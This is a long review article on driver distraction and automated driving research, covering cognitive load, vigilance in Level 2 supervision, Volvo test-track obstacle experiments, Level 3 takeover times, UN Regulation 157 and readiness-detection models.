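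*The prevalence of and crash risk associated with primarily cognitive secondary tasks* (Dingus et al., 2019) used SHRP 2 recordings of everyday driving. Drivers were doing mainly mental secondary tasks in 20.0% of the sampled driving, and most of these cases involved interacting with a passenger. As a group, these tasks did not raise the odds of a crash compared with all driving, and neither did hands-free calls considered separately. The tasks did raise the odds compared with "model driving", in which the driver appeared alert, attentive and sober.

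Both comparisons can be right. Suppose that model driving has a crash risk of 1.0, talking while driving 1.2, and average driving 1.3, because the average includes people who are drunk, sleepy or texting. Talking is then 20% riskier than model driving but about 8% less risky than average driving. The comparison with model driving better predicts what happens if an attentive driver starts a conversation, while the comparison with average driving shows that other problems deserve attention first.

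Traffic Technology Today reports that none of the 275 crashes of greater severity analysed by researchers at VTTI, the institute behind the 100-Car study, involved a hands-free system. The strength of this evidence depends on how common hands-free calls are. Assuming drivers spent 1% of their driving time on them, a sample of 275 crashes would include no such calls about 6% of the time if the calls had no effect on risk, and less than 1% of the time if they doubled it. On that assumption, the result is good evidence against a doubling of risk but cannot rule out a small increase.

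Tom Dingus, then director of VTTI, suggested that a hands-free device may keep drivers more engaged in some situations. Drivers may also choose to call when driving is easy, which would make calls look safer than they are. Video coders cannot see when a silent driver is worrying, so the comparison group includes people under heavy mental load.

Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, proposed the cognitive control hypothesis to reconcile the laboratory and road results. They argue that load impairs the parts of driving that need deliberate control, but not those that have become automatic. A skill becomes automatic when the same cue always calls for the same response and the driver has practised it extensively. Lane keeping is usually automatic. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* describes an experiment in which load impaired driving once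 researchers made it less predictable by adding gusts of wind. It also cites evidence that load makes drivers worse at adapting to traffic signs and to events further down the road.

The hypothesis also explains why the detection response task may exaggerate the danger of mental load. Pressing a button when a light comes on is a new task for most people, so it needs deliberate control. In one pair of experiments, mental load slowed these button presses but not braking when the car ahead braked unexpectedly. A car rapidly getting larger in the windscreen seems to trigger braking without much thought. *Modelling the effect of cognitive load on driver reactions* (Engström, Markkula and Merat, 2017) uses a computer model to apply the same reasoning to a driver behind a braking car.

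If the hypothesis is right, hands-free calls should have little effect on most rear-end crashes but should contribute to crashes at unfamiliar junctions or confusing roadworks. The few hundred serious crashes recorded so far are too few to check this. Testing the hypothesis also requires an independent way to tell which skills are automatic. Otherwise, whenever an experiment finds that load delays braking, defenders of the hypothesis can say that the situation required deliberate control. Goodridge and colleagues expect that taking over from automation may depend more on deliberate control than everyday driving does, because it is rare and unpractised.

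### Too little load and wandering minds

Performance can also suffer when a driver has too little to do. Goodridge and colleagues describe the usual theory as an upside-down U, in which people do difficult tasks best at moderate arousal and worse when bored or overwhelmed. *Low Cognitive Load and Reduced Arousal Impede Practice Effects on Executive Functioning* compares people after two simulated 20-minute drives, one spent only watching the road and one with an added mental task. According to its title, low load held back the improvement people normally show when they repeat mental tests. Those tests measure thinking and decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about driving. Experiments on Level 2 supervision directly address a related problem, the loss of vigilance under automation.

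Underload is hard to detect because its likely signs, such as smaller pupils and a slower heartbeat, also appear in relaxed drivers who are paying attention. Goodridge and colleagues tested another possible sign, tiny fluctuations in pupil size just before an alert. Larger fluctuations had preceded slower reactions in simple laboratory tests, but in the simulator they found only weak evidence of this link, and it became weaker when they smoothed the pupil signal over longer windows.

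An alert for mental distraction could also be counterproductive. Goodridge and colleagues cite evidence that a secondary task can relieve underload by raising arousal, so a conversation may help a bored driver stay awake. A DMS would need to distinguish overload from underload before interrupting.

Mind wandering is even harder to study, because researchers can't start and stop it on demand as they can with the n-back task. They usually have to interrupt people and ask what they were thinking about, which ends the episode and gives only a rough idea of when it began. Halin and colleagues consider whether a system could detect drivers who "look but not see" by working out where they need to look in each situation and checking whether they look there. This requires detailed information about the road, the traffic rules and the driver's earlier glances, and a driver could still look at everything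 required without taking it in.

### Cognitive distraction in 2026 cars and tests

As of 2026, no law or safety rating appears to test whether a car can detect cognitive distraction, and no production car appears to have a publicly validated detector for it. The EU's mandatory distraction warning is based on where the driver is looking. Goodridge and colleagues cite a 2026 Euro NCAP requirement that collision warnings or automatic braking adjust their timing by at least 200 milliseconds for a distracted or impaired driver, but they don't describe a test for mental load. A carmaker could presumably meet the requirement by detecting drivers who look away.

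Alerts would be hard to justify at current accuracy. Dingus and colleagues saw drivers doing mainly mental tasks 20% of the time. If drivers were under load that often, a detector that caught 66.6% of loaded drivers and correctly cleared 66.6% of the others would be right in only about a third of its alerts. Most of the correct alerts would interrupt someone talking to a passenger.

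## Experiments on supervising a Level 2 system

Researchers test how well people supervise a car that steers itself by having them do so in a simulator or on a test track and then staging a problem the automation cannot handle.

### How detection declines during a drive

The vigilance decrement is the gradual loss of attention during a long watch for rare events. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for it in 22 young adults who spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself. The volunteers passed cars stopped at junctions and pressed a button when one was in a dangerous position, a hazard the automation could not detect. They detected 30% fewer of these hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics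 Society. They also tended to react more slowly, and found the task difficult and stressful.

The same researchers then investigated why detection declines, in an experiment that Rice University publicised in *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019). Sixty students supervised a car travelling at 97 km/h through fog. Each stopped car was visible for about a third of a second, and the dangerous ones stuck out 38 cm into the lane. Some students passed a stopped car every two seconds and others every four. Detection fell between the first and second ten minutes and then roughly levelled off. Over the whole drive it fell by 6% in the easiest condition and 20% in the hardest.

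The researchers attributed the decline in detection to overload rather than boredom because students with more cars to inspect did worse. However, overload should also have made detection decline faster in the harder conditions, and it did not reliably do so. *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the more usual hypothesis, that supervising is less demanding than driving. The cause matters because overloaded drivers need rest breaks, while underloaded drivers need more to do. Inspecting a car every two seconds in fog is very different from supervising on an empty motorway, so the experiment cannot settle which problem is more common there.

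Some of the decline also came from the students becoming less willing to press the button. As the drive went on, they pressed it less often for safe cars as well as dangerous ones. Time accounted for about 17% of the variation in how readily they pressed, after allowing for differences between students, but only about 6% of the variation in how well they told dangerous cars from safe ones. The students may have started out expecting more hazards, because 10% of the cars in the practice drive were dangerous, compared with about 5% in the real one.

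Other researchers have not always found a decline. Szalma and colleagues reported in 2014 that detection stayed stable when observers moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene. Vigilance also declines in manual driving, so the useful comparison is between automated and manual driving. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared them in a later experiment and found that the decline was more severe in automated driving.

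In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues found the same on real roads. Participants drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, with and without Level 2 automation, while responding to a detection task. Their responses deteriorated more over time with the automation on. They were slowest in the Volvo, which the researchers attribute to differences between the cars' displays and controls. As with the detection tasks used to measure cognitive load, a slow response to an artificial signal is only indirect evidence that a driver would miss a hazard.

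### Three test-track experiments at Volvo

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) reported the figure that ISO cites, 21 of 76 drivers hitting an obstacle, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each participant supervised a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes the car in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Participants could glimpse the object as they came over a crest, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car in front then hid it until they were about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, away.

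In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should supervise it. They gave no reminders and had programmed the car to brake for an obstacle. Eleven participants looked away for more than 8 seconds at least once, and the longest glance lasted 39.6 seconds. One participant was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one participant steered before the car braked.

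The 16 drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual that stressed their responsibility, and they received attention reminders. A researcher in the back seat watched a video of the driver's face and triggered a message when the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds at once, or spent 12 seconds mostly looking away. If the driver ignored it, a red warning appeared and the car slowed gently. Nobody looked away for more than 8 seconds, and the median share of glances longer than 2 seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%. But these drivers looked away more often than those without reminders, 664 times an hour compared with 566, so the share of time they watched the road rose only from 78.8% to 81.6%. The reminders and better instructions mostly reduced long glances, but the researchers introduced both at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

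Halfway through the drive, the car drifted slowly into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five drivers hit a bag.

In the third experiment, 60 people had half an hour of classroom training, including a video in which the system failed to detect an obstacle on the road. Half of them also had to hold the wheel, and if they let go, they got a message after 5 seconds and a sound after 10. Sixteen of the 60 hit the obstacle during the drive.

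| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |

Nine of the 30 trained drivers who had to hold the wheel hit the obstacle, compared with seven of the 30 who did not. With groups this small, the rule's true effect could be anywhere from a drop of about 16 percentage points in the collision rate to a rise of about 29. The experiment found no evidence that holding the wheel helps, but it does not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

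Almost all 76 drivers were looking at the road in the last two seconds, but only seven of the 21 who crashed had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds earlier. Among the trained drivers, six of the 16 who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle. Inattention just before the hazard may therefore have contributed to some collisions.

Every group that met an obstacle the car would not brake for received reminders, so the experiments cannot show whether reminders reduced collisions. They also had no group that drove the route manually, so some of the 21 drivers who hit the obstacle might have done so without automation too.

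### Wrong expectations and other explanations

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had wrongly predicted what the car would do. These drivers rated their trust in the car to handle the obstacle at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 among those who avoided it. One said they had been about to steer but thought the car would steer around the bag. The researchers argue that half an hour of faultless driving by the car can outweigh what people learned in training.

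Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the videos of the 76 drivers and timed their reactions. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none were among the 26 with low trust. Drivers with high trust began to steer a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and those with low trust 1.9 seconds before. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds between them. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel steered slightly later than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

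Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory that people act when what they see departs from what they expect. A driver who expects the car to brake also expects the obstacle to appear to grow for a moment first, and so waits longer before acting. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which adaptive cruise control failed without warning behind a braking car. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for the car ahead.

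Drivers rated their trust after the event, which weakens the ratings as evidence. A driver who has just hit a rubbish bag may say "I trusted the car" to explain the crash. Twenty-five drivers with high trust avoided the obstacle, so trust alone does not explain who crashed.

Some drivers may not have taken in what they saw. Four of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had not noticed it before the car in front swerved, although the video showed them looking towards it. Victor and colleagues think a wrong prediction is more likely than a failure of perception, but they say their explanation still needs testing. A few drivers may not have cared. Some said that hitting the target in a controlled test was probably not dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag had decided not to intervene.

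According to Pipkorn and colleagues, a further analysis of these experiments by Tivesten and others found three warning signs in drivers' behaviour during the 30 minutes before the obstacle: looking at the road too little, staring at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. About 70% of those who crashed looked at the road too little. A DMS could record all three signs before any hazard appears, so this result is more useful to a carmaker than the trust ratings. But the researchers found the signs by looking back at the same 76 drivers, and the signs need testing on new drivers.

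In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study of a different kind of hazard, drivers also made their first relevant manoeuvre later at Level 2 than in manual driving, and they came closer to a collision. Most drivers acted in anticipation when driving manually. The study also found an isolated difference in when drivers first looked at a pedestrian, but the researchers suspect that this was a chance result.

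### Reminders, hands and lockouts

The Volvo results seem to conflict with an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise. In that experiment, drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road had to put their hands on the wheel as a penalty. These drivers were more successful at intervening when the car drifted out of its lane without warning.

The type of hazard may explain the difference. A driver holding the wheel may counter an abrupt steering error by reflex, but avoiding an obstacle in the car's path requires the driver to decide to act, and holding the wheel does not ensure that. The two studies also applied the rule differently, with Llaneras and colleagues imposing it only on drivers who had ignored a reminder and the Volvo team imposing it from the start. Pipkorn and colleagues add that a hands-on rule might keep drivers from picking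 up a phone, a benefit that the Volvo experiments could not show because the drivers had no such tasks.

Carsten and colleagues describe a test-track study by Yang and others in which people used Tesla's Autopilot with their hands off the wheel and were then asked to take control. Doing another task did not change the average response time, but it lengthened the slow responses, at the 85th percentile. Three times, a participant did not respond at all. A reminder that works for the typical driver could still fail in these cases.

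A reminder to look up helps only if the driver can then recognise the danger quickly. *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* tested this by having people in a stationary car do visual tasks of various lengths before a road scene appeared. How long they had looked away did not affect how often they detected a hazard. This is encouraging for gaze alerts, but the participants only had to press a button when they saw a hazard. They did not have to judge whether the car would deal with it, which many of the Volvo drivers seem to have misjudged.

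Lockouts are harder to study on a track. They are supposed to work because drivers don't want to lose a feature they value on their own journeys, and a volunteer on a 30-minute test drive has little to lose. In the third Volvo experiment, the strongest reminder announced that the car had switched the automation off because of inattention, but the researchers did not measure that reminder's effect separately.

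The reminders in the Volvo experiments were probably also better than those in many cars, because a person measured the drivers' glances from video. Production systems have to measure glances automatically. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, rated 14 production systems in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, and none met all its requirements.

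Some researchers have reversed the roles, so that the human drives and the automation helps only when the driver looks away. *Adaptive automation* describes a simulator test of this idea, in which an eye tracker determined whether the driver was looking at the road display. The drives lasted 350 seconds, with no other traffic or obstacles, and the researchers rewarded good performance on the distracting task. The experiment could therefore test the switching, but not whether the arrangement prevents crashes or leads people to look away more. The second possibility is a serious objection, because drivers who learn that the car takes over when they look away have a reason to do it more often.

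### Steering together with the car

A carmaker can keep drivers involved in the steering instead of reminding them to pay attention. Cooperative steering keeps lane centring on while the driver steers within the lane, for instance to give a lorry more room, whereas non-cooperative steering switches it off as soon as the driver steers. Carmakers may prefer the non-cooperative design so that drivers are not confused about whether the car is still helping. Supporters of cooperative steering argue that drivers who are already steering can correct the car sooner.

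Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, an IIHS study, compared owners of systems that were cooperative at the time (Ford and Nissan) with owners of systems that were not (Tesla and General Motors). In an online survey between August 2023 and March 2024, 1,260 owners watched videos filmed from a car with automation like their own and said what they would do. In one video the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup towing a trailer close to the lane line, and in a third the trailer was swaying out of its lane.

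Owners of cooperative systems were 26% to 36% more likely than other owners to say they would steer to one side of the lane. They were 40% less likely to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the trailer when it stayed in its lane, and 48% less likely when it swayed. On the clear road, the two groups hardly differed in hands-off driving. Mueller called the differences "sizable" in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, but they were modest in absolute terms because few owners in either group said they would let go. With the swaying trailer, about 5% of owners of cooperative systems chose no hands, compared with about 10% of the others.

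The owners had chosen their cars, so people who buy Fords and Nissans may differ from those who buy Teslas and Cadillacs. The analysis adjusted for how often owners usually drove hands-free, but it could not remove every such difference. Most owners in all four groups also believed that their system was cooperative. Mueller and colleagues infer that the design influences drivers without their noticing, which is possible but harder to believe than an effect that drivers notice. An experiment that randomly assigned people to the two kinds of steering and then staged a hazard would be a much better test.

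Mueller and colleagues suggest going further by requiring drivers to steer regularly to keep using the system. But most Level 2 systems work mainly on straight roads, where there is little steering to share.

### Staged hazards and short drives

The artificial conditions of these experiments can make drivers look better or worse than they are. The Volvo participants knew they were in a study, with two test leaders in the car and no phones in use in the first experiment. About every six minutes someone asked how sleepy they were, which may have kept some of them awake. Drivers alone on a motorway are probably less attentive. But participants may also have trusted Volvo not to let its employees come to harm, and so waited for the car to act when they would have grabbed the wheel on a real road.

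Short experiments probably lead researchers to underestimate complacency. Some drivers trusted the car completely after half an hour, but owners have months to learn how it behaves. IIHS reported in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers in a month-long field study found ways to do other things while still meeting the car's attention requirements.

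The hazards are also far too frequent to represent real driving. In the 2019 vigilance experiment, a dangerous car appeared on average every 38 or 75 seconds, depending on the condition. On the Volvo track, drivers met an obstacle after about 35 km, whereas Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one severe or fatal crash per 39 million km. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) compared classic vigilance research with published driving experiments. They found little overlap between the tasks and large differences between simulator and road studies, and concluded that researchers still need to work out what vigilance means in everyday driving.

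The 28% collision rate in the Volvo experiments therefore estimates how often a particular group of people collide with a particular hazard once it has appeared, not how often Level 2 cars crash. Comparisons between groups on the same track are more reliable, because the artificial conditions affect both groups, but they need many more participants. If 30% of drivers hit an obstacle without a safeguard, an experiment with 30 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the safeguard's effect only if it cut the collision rate to about 4% or less.

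## Takeover experiments at Level 3 and above

When a takeover request sounds at Level 3, safety depends on how soon the driver can drive properly again. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on this, nearly all in simulators.

### The standard experiment

A volunteer in a simulator reads, uses a tablet or does a memory task such as the n-back while the car drives itself along a motorway. After a few minutes the car issues a takeover request, often because crashed vehicles block the lane ahead. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach the obstacle or the edge of its operational design domain. At 130 km/h, a budget of 7 seconds, a common choice for distracted drivers, puts the obstacle about 253 metres away, and 10 seconds puts it about 361 metres away.

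Researchers time how long the volunteer takes to look at the road, grip the wheel and make the first deliberate steering or braking movement, which usually marks the end of the takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that researchers generally detect this movement when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. *When Context Dominates* used 1 degree and 1% instead. A lower threshold gives a shorter takeover time for the same driver, but it may count an accidental nudge as a takeover.

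Researchers also score the quality of the takeover, for instance by how hard the driver brakes, how far the car strays from its lane and how close it comes to a collision. Liang and colleagues found 38 different measures and no agreed standard, so two studies can judge the same manoeuvre differently. A driver who brakes abruptly may score well on one measure for keeping well clear of the obstacle but badly on another because the experience was unpleasant.

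### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Most of the studies tested several conditions, which gave 520 average takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres.

The extremes come from very different tasks. In one experiment, people had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave them a 60-second countdown, and they took 19.8 seconds. To find out what causes such differences, Zhang and colleagues looked at experiments that compared two conditions directly:

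| Change in conditions | Average effect on mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
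| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Eriksson and Stanton found the same pattern in an earlier review of 25 studies, where the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds to take over and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a driver's ability to act quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking over. A short takeover time may therefore mean that the driver was alert, or only that the situation was frightening.

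Holding a phone delays a takeover much more than looking at a fixed screen does. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that moving the arms from the task to the controls takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. They conclude that drivers should not hold devices if an urgent takeover is possible. Age had no consistent effect, even though most comparisons were between people in their twenties or younger and people in their sixties or seventies. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions with more caution.

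These averages probably make drivers look better than they are. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people were tested in more than one condition, and people were about a second faster the second time. An owner may get plenty of practice at routine takeovers, such as at the end of a traffic jam, but none at emergencies. The averages also leave out people who never responded. If 19 of 20 volunteers take over in about 2.7 seconds and one does nothing until the car hits the obstacle, the reported average is still 2.7 seconds. However, only five of the studies used a real car, and people may hurry less when they know that a crash cannot hurt them.

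Zhang and colleagues warn against deriving a safe time budget from their results, because crashes come from the slowest drivers. However, they found that in conditions with a longer average takeover time, takeover times also varied more between drivers (a correlation of 0.82). A condition that slows the typical driver therefore probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

### Takeovers without time pressure

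Most takeovers on real roads would not be urgent, because a car's motorway exit is usually known well in advance. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested non-urgent takeovers with 26 people in a simulated automated car travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h). The participants either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. Their takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more.

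At 113 km/h, a car covers about 800 metres in the 25.7 seconds the slowest driver took. That driver might have been much quicker in an emergency, so the figure shows how long people choose to take when they are not under pressure. It is still useful for planned handovers, because a car that allows too little time rushes drivers who would rather look around first. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) concludes that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers, not just the average.

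### From the first touch to stable driving

The first steering movement doesn't show that the driver has understood the traffic or that the car is under control. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* describes a Level 3 design that divides the takeover into reaction ($T_1$), in which the driver looks up and reaches for the wheel; control resumption ($T_2$), in which the driver begins to steer or brake with some force; and stabilisation ($T_3$), in which the car's sideways movement settles down. The takeover is feasible if

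$$\frac{d_{\text{hazard}} - d_{\text{safe}}}{v} \geq T_1 + T_2 + T_3$$

Here $d_{\text{hazard}}$ is the distance to the hazard, $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car must keep from it, and $v$ is the car's speed. If a car travelling at 130 km/h is 300 metres from a hazard and must stay 50 metres from it, the driver has 6.9 seconds. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react, 1.5 to resume control and 5 to stabilise the car needs 8 seconds, so the car should brake while it warns the driver. Counting only the 3 seconds to the first input would wrongly suggest that the driver had time to spare.

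Different factors also affect the different stages of a takeover. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* describes a simulator experiment in which 30 people took over in 18 situations that varied in visibility, following distance and the behaviour of the car ahead. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react, and none of these factors significantly changed that time. Following distance and the behaviour of the car ahead did affect how long drivers then needed to regain control.

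*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of their surroundings put their hands back on the wheel sooner but did not always take over faster, especially in complex situations. Several studies also found no link between awareness before the takeover and takeover quality, while stress and cognitive load made takeovers worse. A DMS that only checked whether a Level 3 driver had recently looked at the road would therefore predict takeover quality poorly.

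### How much time to allow

Liang and colleagues found recommendations that drivers get between 5 and 15 seconds' warning before a takeover. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviewers who considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and one group that judged 10 seconds adequate. Some researchers doubt that 7 seconds is enough, because drivers still know little about the traffic around them when they take over. Others found 7 seconds suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

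Longer time budgets help only up to a point, because drivers who receive a request long before they can see any reason for it may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. They found an average measured takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Subtracting the measured times from the budgets that researchers recommended left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds, or 312 metres at 130 km/h.

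The buffer is the larger part, so an error in predicting the takeover time may matter less than the choice of buffer. But the 6 seconds is an average of recommendations based on different criteria. One team tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that 4 was the shortest to meet its chosen collision rate, while another based its recommendation on the comfort of elderly drivers, who preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. The average is therefore a reasonable starting point for design but not a safety limit.

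### Driver availability under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets the conditions for approving "automated lane keeping systems", the legal name for Level 3 motorway systems. It came into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and a later version raised the limit to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

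The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. It must issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request, if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. To judge availability, it looks for signs such as blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the car's controls. The driver counts as available only if the car has detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds.

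Once the driver counts as unavailable, the car must warn them immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand and intensify it within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand started. It slows gently and stops with its hazard lights on, in its lane or, if it can change lanes, in a safer place such as the hard shoulder.

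If a driver faints just after blinking and moving, the car may take up to 30 seconds to detect it, warn for 15 seconds and then wait 10 seconds before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 2 km in those 55 seconds. It drives itself throughout, so the delay is dangerous only if the driver has to take over during that time. After a severe failure, the car may start to stop without waiting.

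The rules make Level 3 takeovers less urgent than those in many experiments. If the car knows of an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres in the 10 seconds and, if it brakes at 4 m/s², another 163 metres before it stops, which is more than half a kilometre in total. Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings can arise without notice, and the car must then issue the demand when it detects them. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. An experiment that gives the driver 7 seconds to avoid a crashed car is therefore closer to a test of what happens when the automation doesn't meet these requirements.

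When the driver takes hold of the wheel after a transition demand, the regulation also requires the system to confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by looking mainly at the road ahead, before it hands over control. However, the driver can override the system at any time. The car must also suspend films and games on its own displays when the demand starts. It can't do this for a phone in the driver's hand, which is the distraction that slowed drivers most in the meta-analysis.

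Blinking and movement show whether a driver is awake, which is the right thing to check at Level 3, but they are a poor guide to how quickly the driver could take over. A driver with a laptop and a meal on their lap would pass this check as easily as one with empty hands.

### Level 3 cars in Germany, Japan, the US and China

Honda was first to market with a Level 3 system. From March 2021 it leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan that could drive themselves in motorway congestion at up to 50 km/h, and it has since ended production of the model. Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot under Regulation 157 in December 2021, initially for speeds up to 60 km/h. Drivers had 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request. If they did not, the car braked to a stop with its hazard lights on, then called the emergency services and unlocked the doors for rescuers.

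Mercedes and BMW have since pulled back from Level 3 in Germany. Neither the US nor China applies Regulation 157. Mercedes had obtained permission separately in Nevada and California, and its withdrawal left American buyers without an eyes-off car.

China is moving in the other direction. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, one from Changan for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand for expressways in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Designated fleet operators were to run the cars at first, so the approvals did not allow general sale to private drivers. Volkswagen's tests in Hefei are part of the same push.

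Few Level 3 cars have reached private owners, so nearly all knowledge of takeovers in these cars comes from experiments. Researchers know little about how people respond to takeover requests after a year of ownership, or how often they don't respond at all.

### Predicting whether a driver is ready

If a car could estimate how ready a driver is, it could issue the takeover request earlier to someone who needs more time, or stop without issuing one. Rezaei and Azarmi (2025), in *Driver-Net*, trained a neural network to estimate readiness using recordings of 30 drivers in the University of Leeds simulator. Three cameras filmed each driver from the front, the side and over the shoulder. The network classified a driver as ready or not ready from 1.6 seconds of video.

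The headline accuracy is 95.8%, but the detailed results list that figure as the network's precision. The best accuracy they list is 95.4%, from five-fold cross-validation. Always answering "not ready" would have scored about 60% on the same data. In another test, on a fixed set of 398 videos, the network scored 95.1%. The published counts imply that only about 41 of them showed a ready driver, so always answering "not ready" would have scored about 90%. Rezaei and Azarmi do not say whether they kept each driver's videos together when splitting the data. If they did not, all these scores are probably too high.

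The larger problem is that the readiness labels were reviewers' judgments. Two expert reviewers watched each clip and labelled its last frame, about two seconds after a takeover request, and the network learned to reproduce those labels. Its score therefore does not measure whether the drivers it called ready took over faster or better. The clips also included manual driving, in which a driver usually has hands on the wheel and would look ready. Hand position alone gave 69.3% accuracy and body posture 71.1%, while head direction alone gave 43.2%. The reviewers may have called drivers ready because they saw hands on the wheel.

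*When Context Dominates* measured driving in a simulator session after participants had worn body sensors for a week. Each of the 38 drivers took over six times, for either a pedestrian who stepped into the road or a crashed car in the left lane, while doing nothing, talking or doing a 2-back memory task. The time from the driver's first input to clearing the hazard was about 15.1 seconds for the pedestrian and 6.5 seconds shorter for the crashed car. Neither talking nor the 2-back significantly changed this time. The researchers concluded that the type of hazard matters most.

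That conclusion is weaker than it looks. *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same experiment, reports that every driver met the pedestrian first and the crashed car afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from practice, which Zhang and colleagues found shortened takeover time by about a second. Practice alone is unlikely to explain 6.5 seconds, but the length of the manoeuvre also depends on the hazard, since passing a parked car can take less time than waiting for a pedestrian. The simulator recorded the car's movements only once a second, so its data cannot show small differences in how soon drivers reacted.

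Hakiminejad and colleagues defined readiness as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first input, which at least ties it to behaviour. This time was longest when drivers who were talking encountered the pedestrian, and they suggest that conversation delays responses. But they found significant differences only between the two hazards. For the same hazard, drivers who were talking did not differ reliably from drivers who were doing nothing.

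The researchers collected the week of sensor data to find out whether stress and poor sleep make people less ready, but they have not yet tested this. They did find that 82% of the variation in a measure of heart rate variability during sleep was between people. Only 15% of the variation in self-rated sleep quality was between people, and most of the rest was from night to night. A car could therefore measure an owner's typical heart rate variability once, but it would need new information about the owner's sleep quality every morning.

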